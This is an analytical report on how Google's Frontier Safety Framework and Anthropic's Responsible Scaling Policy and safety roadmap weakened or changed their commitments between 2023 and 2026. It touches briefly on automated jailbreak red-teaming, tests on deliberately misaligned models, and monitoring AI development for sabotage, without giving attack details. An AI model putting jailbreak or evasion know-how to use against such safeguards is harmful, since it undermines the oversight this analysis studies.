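Google's language on pausing in its *Frontier Safety Framework* has become weaker. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model reached the testing threshold before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else take additional steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 (2025) omits the sentence. Version 1.0 is the strongest Google has published on pausing, though one critic responded to it with a post called *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and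 unambitious*.

Other revisions strengthened the framework. In version 2.0, Google said its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 dropped this condition, although it let Google take rivals' weaker safeguards into account when judging the risk of a release. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the three misuse thresholds to protect better against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

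Version 3.1 also changed a promise that anyone could check. In version 3.0, Google said it would update the framework at least once a year. It now says the framework "will be reviewed" that often, and Google could review it without publishing anything. Google doesn't include this change among the six it lists for version 3.1.

### How the AI R&D threshold lost its number

The lower of the two AI R&D thresholds is meant to identify models that greatly speed up AI progress. Google recommends stronger security for these models than for those that reach the misuse thresholds, because a thief could use one to build still more powerful AI.

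| Version | Wording of the threshold | Number | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab" | "e.g." 3X | None stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "e.g. 2x" | 2020–2024 rates |
| 3.0 and 3.1, September 2025 and April 2026 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" | None | "Historical rates" |

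Under version 2.0, an evaluator could choose a measure of AI progress, estimate its rate in 2020–2024, and check whether the current rate was twice as high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training methods became 3 times as efficient each year in that period. At double the pace, they would make the same gain every six months, becoming 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient each year. An evaluator who found that efficiency was growing by a factor of 4 a year could say that progress was well short of Google's example, while one who found a factor of 10 could ask Google why it hadn't declared that a model had reached the threshold.

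The 2x figure would have given the two sides something definite to argue about. Google could have replied that the evaluator had used the wrong measure, that the extra progress came from more chips and staff instead of from AI, or that "e.g." made the 2x only an illustration.

Under the current wording, the evaluator has to guess how much acceleration is "substantial" and which years are "historical". The choice of years can decide whether the threshold is met. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 30% a year. Compared with a fixed starting point, the pace is 1.3 times as fast after one year, 1.69 times after two and about 2.2 times after three, which passes the old example. But if each year is compared with the one before, the pace is always 1.3 times as fast, and Google could reasonably say each time that this wasn't substantial. The wording allows this year-by-year comparison, though there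 is no sign that Google uses it.

Dropping "can" may matter as much as dropping the number. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the threshold based on what tests showed it could do. Now it must already have sped up AI progress. The alert threshold should give Google some warning, but Google decides where to set it.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. They didn't say that Google had removed the number, or why. They may have meant that the definitions now focused on worse dangers, but few readers would guess from "sharpened" that one had become less precise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts the change as a weakening.

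There is a reasonable case for dropping the number. Researchers have no agreed measure of AI progress, and efficiency, test scores and research output could each give a different answer. There is also no obvious reason why danger should begin at exactly 2x, and evaluators with that number in mind might wait too long if a model became dangerous at 1.5x. Google says that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

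But "e.g." already left room for judgement. And these arguments apply only to the 2x figure, so they don't explain why Google also dropped the years 2020–2024.

The higher AI R&D threshold arguably became easier to test. In version 2.0, a model would reach it by fully automating "the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost". Now a model must be able to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google could test a model against a team more easily than against a pipeline, though "any team" could mean one team or all of them.

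In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applied the current approach to Argon, the company's most powerful model. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. The framework no longer has a figure for judging what is "significant". As a separate precaution, Google had said on 30 September that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

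### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

A 2025 dispute showed what can happen when a promise to publish has no deadline. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety evaluations, on significant new public models, but they didn't say how soon after a release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety testing. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. Google published a card in mid-April and a fuller one later that month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said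 it was meeting its public commitments.

The critics had a good point that a model card can't help people decide whether to use a model they are already using. But Google did publish the card before general availability, as Doshi had said it would. If Google had promised a card by the day the public could first use a model, the card would clearly have been late. Instead, Google could decide what counted as experimental, much as OpenAI decides which deployments are "major".

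The framework's disclosure clause has no deadline either. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google promises only to "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", and only where this would help make AI safer.

### The five questions

The table covers two promises from version 3.1 of the framework and the 2023 promise to publish reports on new models.

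| | Assess new frontier models | Release a model past the AI R&D threshold only if the risk is acceptable | Publish reports on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Google | An unnamed "governance function" at Google | Google |
| What do they do? | Test how close the model is to each threshold | Decide whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough | Publish a report that includes safety evaluations |
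| By when? | Before the first outside release, with an exception for low-risk releases | Before outside release or high-risk internal use | No deadline |
| What could an outsider see? | The results that Google publishes | Google's account of its decision, if it publishes one | The report, or its absence |
| What follows from failure? | No consequence stated in the framework | No consequence stated in the framework | Public criticism, in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro |

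The promise to assess new models is the closest to being checkable, because anyone can see when a model is publicly released. Google could make it fully checkable by promising to publish the assessment results on the day of release.

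## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its removal in 2026

Google wrote that it "would put on hold" development if safeguards weren't ready, and later dropped the sentence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a firmer promise of the same kind in September 2023 and built its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), around it. It removed the promise in February 2026. Anthropic keeps dated copies of each version and a changelog, so outsiders can trace how the promise changed almost clause by clause.

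### The promise in 2023

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods.

The procedures depended on a model's AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic based these levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures ready before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures ready before anyone used the model. The containment measures were mainly meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

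| Level | Capabilities, as described in 2023 | Safeguards, as described in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as an AI that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, as in Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy | Security against criminals and terrorists, and a failed attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model |
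| ASL-4 | A guess, with a promise to define them before training an ASL-3 model | A sketch that included outside audits |
| ASL-5 and above | Undefined | Undefined |

ASL-3 was fairly precise. Anthropic listed five sample tasks to test for autonomy, including writing a simple program that spreads itself across undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks, which meant three of the five. Anthropic said it would probably change the tasks, but another laboratory could have run this test and got a result.

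Anthropic also planned to detect danger early by testing a model each time its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which models would become dangerous. In a hypothetical example where models become dangerous at 600 units, the warning threshold would be 100. A model tested at 99 units would narrowly avoid the warning, but its next test, at 396 units, would trigger it well before the model reached 600.

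Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if the alarm went off before the next level's containment measures were ready. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. Otherwise, it had to define the next level and put the containment measures in place before resuming. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause, a promise outsiders would have struggled to check.

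A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls, all of which it considered low-risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one domain weren't designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic could report the three-day delay only because its rule set a precise deadline. It then loosened the rule, extending the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed tests, and dropping the figure for the margin because nobody could yet measure it confidently.

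### The levels that Anthropic never finished

Under version 1.0, Anthropic couldn't resume training a model that was close to the next level until it had defined that level, so leaving ASL-4 undefined should have prolonged the pause rather than created a loophole. The weakness was that Anthropic itself would write the definition, just as OpenAI writes the standard that ends a halt at its Critical threshold.

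In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update described two capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3: substantially helping a state's weapons programme and dramatically accelerating AI progress. But Anthropic never specified the ASL-4 safeguards in detail, promising only to do so before training or deploying a model that needed them.

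### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that it expected most changes to the policy to be incremental. It described one situation that might justify loosening the policy substantially, an "extreme emergency" in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would loosen the policy only in consultation with governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

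A careless American competitor probably would not have qualified. Anthropic also ruled out using other companies' models as a baseline for judging how much danger its own models added. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a much broader clause in a footnote. It applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Unlike the earlier clause, this one did not require the other developer to be a bad actor or Anthropic to consult a government first. Anthropic did have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and put significant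 effort into persuading the US government to act. Anthropic left the clause out of its list of that version's most notable changes.

Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was safely below a threshold, and if it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. Without such substitutes, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

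### What happened when the promise came due

Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. It couldn't show that its models would significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer make a strong case that they wouldn't, so it activated the standard's safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. These are AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

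Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the RSP. He isn't neutral about the policy's benefits, but he was arguing for replacing the old version, so he had little reason to exaggerate what it had achieved.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. Version 2.0 covered theft by employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 on that date, and the company activated ASL-3 later that month.

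Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it wrote the earlier wording. Karnofsky has since said that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security required, and that stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the old wording did require that, then without the revision Anthropic would have needed an equally strong substitute or a pause.

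### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) with version 3.0. In version 2.2, Anthropic had called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) has no such sentence. It has a table that lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do in one column, and what the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry column if other developers don't, mainly because pausing alone might leave less careful developers in front.

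Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights from theft by states. In version 3.0, roughly the same protection, level 4 on RAND's security scale, is only a recommendation in the industry column.

The remaining unconditional promises are fairly modest. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from its models. It will also publish safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding, keep a Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for anonymous complaints, and commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures.

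Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors and on whether it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. That term roughly means a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
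| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic makes the third promise for models of any capability. If a rival published a cheap way to halve the number of successful attacks on its safeguards, outsiders could reasonably ask why Anthropic hadn't adopted it. Anthropic could reply that the method would cost more to run on Claude, and few outsiders could contradict it.

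The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or one in which Anthropic can't tell whether any are. These may well be the most likely situations, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario applies. Under version 2.0, Anthropic needed a reason to lower its safeguards, but now it has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors.

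Part of the old escape clause remains in the requirements for Risk Reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

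### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the table doesn't cover. It described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The sentence gives outsiders some idea of Anthropic's attitude, but they couldn't show that the company had failed to strongly consider a pause.

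A second, more substantial April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to require an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic also now needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes one disclosure rule stricter and another looser. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to share the completely unredacted report with all staff who have regular clearance, only with 200 employees. Staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Version 3.4 also revises the AI research threshold again, which affects when the promises to delay apply, but the promises themselves are the same as in February.

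### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". His best evidence is what Anthropic employees had said about the policy. A critic had complained that it wasn't clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

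Hubinger defends himself by saying that he had said only where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz didn't think this was a natural reading of the original comments. The quotation supports Mowshowitz, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would pause, and a line that Anthropic could move before reaching it wouldn't have answered that.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might weaken key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He was not at Anthropic when it made the promise.

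The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. Giving notice is better than breaking a promise without warning, but people may already have relied on the promise by then. Habryka's complaint is that the RSP made it more acceptable to work at Anthropic and quietened its critics.

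In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it thought would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, dropping the promise and saying why. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

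Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible alarm, and doubt that a report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction. They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. This suggests that the change did little damage, but also that the original promise was weak. They suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. That would have been much easier to check than the promise to pause.

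### How binding the promise was

Every version of the policy gave Anthropic's board the power to change it, so the company was entitled to rewrite it. But version 1.0 gave readers good reason to expect a firmer commitment than they got. In it, Anthropic said that most changes would be incremental, described only one kind of emergency that might justify loosening the policy substantially, and refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and justifies it mainly by what other companies might do.

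Karnofsky has a better case from October 2024 onwards, because Anthropic warned in the broader footnote that a competitor's conduct could lead it to lower its safeguards. But that warning was about a competitor that had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic didn't claim in February 2026 that this had happened. It wrote that the situation it was worried about, in which one developer pauses while others carry on, "has not yet arisen".

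Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to keep it at the higher levels, and the circumstances it had earlier given as grounds for withdrawal had not arisen. It was entitled to do this, but it is fair to say that it broke the expectation that version 1.0 created. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the promise was precise only up to ASL-3 and delegated almost nothing, since Anthropic interpreted the rules and could rewrite them. The promise was binding enough to make the company build better classifiers, but nobody found out whether it would have made Anthropic accept a long pause.

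### The five questions

The table compares the original promise with two from version 3.0: to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and to publish Risk Reports.

| | Pause when safeguards lag (1.0) | Delay if clearly ahead (3.0) | Publish Risk Reports (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What do they do? | Stop training or hold back a release until the safeguards are ready | Hold back development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Publish an assessment of the risk from its models, with redactions |
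| By when? | When tests show that a model is close to the next level | When it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Every three to six months |
| What could an outsider see? | Test results, "where possible", after release | Whatever Anthropic discloses about its lead and any delay | The report, or its absence |
| What follows from failure? | A report to the board and the trust, with no outside penalty stated | Internal "corrective action", with no outside penalty stated | The same, except that outsiders would notice |

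The 2023 promise to pause was about a more important action than publishing Risk Reports, but the promise to publish them is the only clearly checkable one of the three. If Anthropic stopped publishing them, anyone could tell within about six months. Anthropic could make its promise to delay easier to check by stating in each Risk Report whether it believes it has a clear lead, and giving its evidence.

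## Anthropic's dated safety goals and how it graded them

The policy in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause also requires the company to publish safety goals. Anthropic lists them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a web page covering security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. The first goals date from 19 February 2026, and by October enough deadlines had passed for outsiders to compare the goals with Anthropic's reported results.

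Anthropic doesn't treat the goals as binding and says its roadmaps are "subject to change". It says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious just because it can't carry them out, and it promises to report whether it met each one, which it judges itself. It redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full text.

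Anthropic keeps good records of changes to its goals. By late November 2026 it had logged twelve updates, one of which only corrected a mistyped date. It keeps the earlier wording of finished and altered goals in an archive, *Previous goals*, so readers can compare what it set out to do with what it later said it had done.

### Twelve goals

The first roadmap had eight goals. Anthropic has since added two security projects, which came out of the first goal in the table, and two policy goals.

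| Goal | First target date | Change | Outcome declared by Anthropic | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed | That Anthropic named two projects |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed on 29 March, with no follow-up goal | The announcement, but not the report |
| Mock secure research environment, first stage | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | Substance "broadly achieved", without the physical security | Only Anthropic's description |
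| Policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None | Fulfilled by the Advanced AI Framework | The framework and its date |
| Prototype of provable inference | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | Achieved | A related system that Anthropic released in November |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | One deadline reworded in July | Retired on 19 October | Published documents, but not the checks on training data |
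| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | The summary figures |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Whatever Anthropic reports |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Whatever Anthropic reports |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | Whatever Anthropic reports |
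| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Whether Anthropic publishes it |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Whether Anthropic publishes it, or a reason for not doing so |

The policy roadmap was the simplest goal to check. Anthropic had promised to share "ambitious policy proposals" by 1 July. Constantin (2026) covered the resulting framework on 10 June in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, so Anthropic was at least three weeks early, although it didn't record the goal as fulfilled until 8 July. Anyone can read the proposals, though people may disagree about whether they are ambitious.

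Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which means it doesn't keep records of how they use its models. This protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic wrote an internal report on the problem, which outsiders can't read, and promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, it announced that it wouldn't publish one. It said it had begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models and would publish its thinking, but it gave no date for either.

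### The security projects

One of the two projects Anthropic chose in April was a small mock-up of how its staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical controls. The first stage was to list what this would require and roughly estimate the costs and timelines. Ten days before this stage was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it wanted to put the resources into its broader security goal and had come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

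In October, Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much such security would slow its work. It "did not focus on" the physical controls, but these belonged to the project as a whole and not clearly to the first stage, so "broadly achieved" is a defensible grade. Anthropic also said it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had been sceptical of isolated networks in May, so it may have changed its mind.

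The postponement is harder to assess. Anthropic presented it as a choice between two security goals, and its reasons are plausible. But a company with too few engineers to meet both deadlines could give the same explanation, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had chosen to delay the work or had been unable to do it.

The other project was provable inference, a way to show that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Without it, an attacker who had secretly altered a model might go unnoticed. Anthropic reported building a prototype that ran on its production systems. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic (the pieces of text that models read and write), which revealed one harmless error.

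On 2 November, Anthropic published *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), along with a technical report on a system called FlashProve. A model provider using FlashProve first commits to a model, then produces a cryptographic proof that this model generated each response. FlashProve is open source, so outsiders can test it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so FlashProve is probably not the prototype that Anthropic was running in production and graded in October.

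### Beating the bug bounty

Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). In February it set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. The method would target the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

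The company also said in advance that it would judge the result by writing a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. None of its other original goals had such an explicit test of success.

Anthropic declared success almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the best human submissions to the bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. Across eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, the system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled the best human submission in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

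Luck is unlikely to explain this result. If the system and the best human had been evenly matched, and the 24 comparisons independent, the system would have had about a 1 in 670,000 chance of winning at least 23. The comparisons weren't independent, because a trick that gets an answer past one classifier may also work against the next. But even if only the eight questions count as separate tests, the chance of winning all eight would be 1 in 256.

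How Anthropic chose the questions and scored the answers matters more. It judged the submissions itself, and its summary doesn't explain the scoring or include the jailbreaks. There are good reasons not to publish working methods for getting help with biological weapons, but a qualified outsider could have scored both sets of answers confidentially.

The system could also win the comparison without meeting the goal. Suppose participants found ten kinds of jailbreak for one question, and the system found just one, which was worse than any of theirs. The system would win, but Anthropic would still have needed the participants to learn about the other ten. Anthropic says it also judged its findings to be more substantial "in aggregate", but the figures it gave compare only the best entries. Those figures also cover only biological weapons, although the goal included chemical weapons.

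Even so, beating the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons, and tying in the other, is a strong result. Anthropic said it planned to publish a longer account. If that account included the scoring method and the number of distinct jailbreaks on each side, outsiders could judge how well the result met the goal, even without seeing any jailbreaks.

### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's published account of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. The alignment goal, due on 1 October 2026, was a set of measures for making sure that Anthropic trained Claude accordingly. The company would:

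- keep the public Constitution in step with the one it used internally;
- check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards (the material that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training) for serious conflicts with the Constitution;
- assess each important new model's behaviour, using interpretability as well as ordinary tests;
- "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned, probably by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

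On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date and that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, though it had been less confident about it than about the rest of the assessment work. It had also tested its methods on misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had run the check on training data at first, but no longer did routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a recent repeat had found nothing either.

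Stopping a check that duplicates other work is a sensible response to evidence, and Anthropic announced the decision. But a check can find nothing because the data is clean or because it isn't sensitive enough. This one relied on Claude to detect conflicts, so it may have missed any that Claude couldn't recognise.

Sample size matters too. If a check finds no problems in *n* randomly chosen examples, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If Anthropic had checked 3,000 examples from a set of 10 million and found nothing, the rate could still have been as high as about 0.1 percent, or 10,000 bad examples. If the check detected only half of the bad examples in the sample, that limit would double to 20,000. Anthropic gave neither a sample size nor a detection rate when it retired the goal.

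Anthropic could measure the detection rate by planting examples that conflict with the Constitution and counting how many each review process catches. If the existing reviews caught everything that the new check did, dropping the new check would clearly count as learning. If the new check caught examples that the others missed, Anthropic would have given up a useful safeguard because it hadn't needed it yet.

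Retiring the whole goal looks more like a retreat. One redundant check is no reason to stop working towards more thorough red-teaming, where Anthropic admits it did less than it intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on deliberately adversarial training, so outsiders can read about some of this work. But they can't compare it with Anthropic's plan, because the company never said how much red-teaming would count as thorough.

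Anthropic says it needs time to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. A new alignment goal with a date and a defined amount of red-teaming would be good evidence that it was sincere. As of late November, alignment was the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal.

The one remaining promise is that Anthropic plans to publish any new version of the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Until July, the 90 days ran from "relevant internal updates". Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but it can make the deadline later. If Anthropic adopted a new version internally on 1 January and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 June, it would have had to publish by 1 April on a natural reading of the old wording, but by 30 August under the new wording.

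### How Anthropic worded the open goals

The largest open goal is to improve security "across the board" by July 2027. Anthropic has a list of key improvements and aims to make "a strong majority" of them. Mowshowitz noted that this goal came "with many details", but because Anthropic redacts the public roadmap, outsiders can't be sure they have the whole list. If the list had 20 items, 11 would be a majority, but people could disagree about whether 14 was a strong one. Anthropic could publish how many items there are and how many it needs to complete without revealing what they are.

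The wording also fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for the goal, that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". By that reasoning, making 18 of 20 improvements might achieve little if an attacker could get in through a gap left by the other two. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the goal. This makes the goal more ambitious, but a later claim of a "strong majority" may refer to a different list from the one Anthropic had in February.

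The two goals due on 1 January 2027 are even more open to interpretation. One is to move "toward" an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for sabotage and other threats. Almost any progress would meet this goal. The other is titled "fully automated attack investigations", but Anthropic's description allows "minimal" human involvement, and the initial work covers only possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

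For the policy framework on the pace of AI development, Anthropic promises to "either publish a proposal or publish an explanation of why we decided not to". Outsiders can easily check whether it has done either by 15 January 2027. But this is a promise to report a decision, and a two-paragraph explanation would satisfy it. The data-retention goal allowed a similar choice, and Anthropic chose not to set a goal. The wording still has some value, because Anthropic can't quietly abandon the framework without missing a deadline.

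The dates matter because Anthropic thinks its AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have accomplished "most" of its goals by then. But its largest security goal isn't due until July 2027, so Anthropic might have such an AI for months before it finished protecting it. In November, Anthropic still listed systematic alignment audits among the things it expected to have in place by early 2027, although it had retired the goal that covered them.

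### The proposal due on 15 December

The goal with the nearest deadline is to publish a policy proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with much deeper access than usual. Anthropic said the proposal would cover who should fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. When Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) came out in September, there were no standards for evaluators' access and no settled way of funding them, so a useful proposal would have to do more than endorse the idea.

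As of 5 December 2026, Anthropic had apparently not published a separate proposal, but it still had ten days to do so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), came closest. It suggested an "early outline" of possible legislation based on five principles. One is embedded evaluators, and two others concern the speed of AI development, the subject of the goal due in January.

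Anthropic might decide that the essay meets one or both goals, as it decided that the Advanced AI Framework met the earlier one. Readers could check that decision against the questions about funding, access and independence that Anthropic said it would answer.

### Do public goals force anything?

Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function". Many of the goals need people from different departments to work together, and a public deadline may persuade managers to prioritise that work. Anthropic believes that its Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect on the ASL-3 protections, which required several unrelated measures, including classifiers, limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems and two-person authorisation for some actions.

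ASL-3 only partly supports the argument, because Anthropic had more at stake when the old policy could have forced it to withdraw a model. In October 2024, Anthropic had published "non-binding descriptions" of the safeguards it was planning, so it could change the details but still had to meet the standard. Nothing in the roadmap stops Anthropic from releasing a model if it misses a goal.

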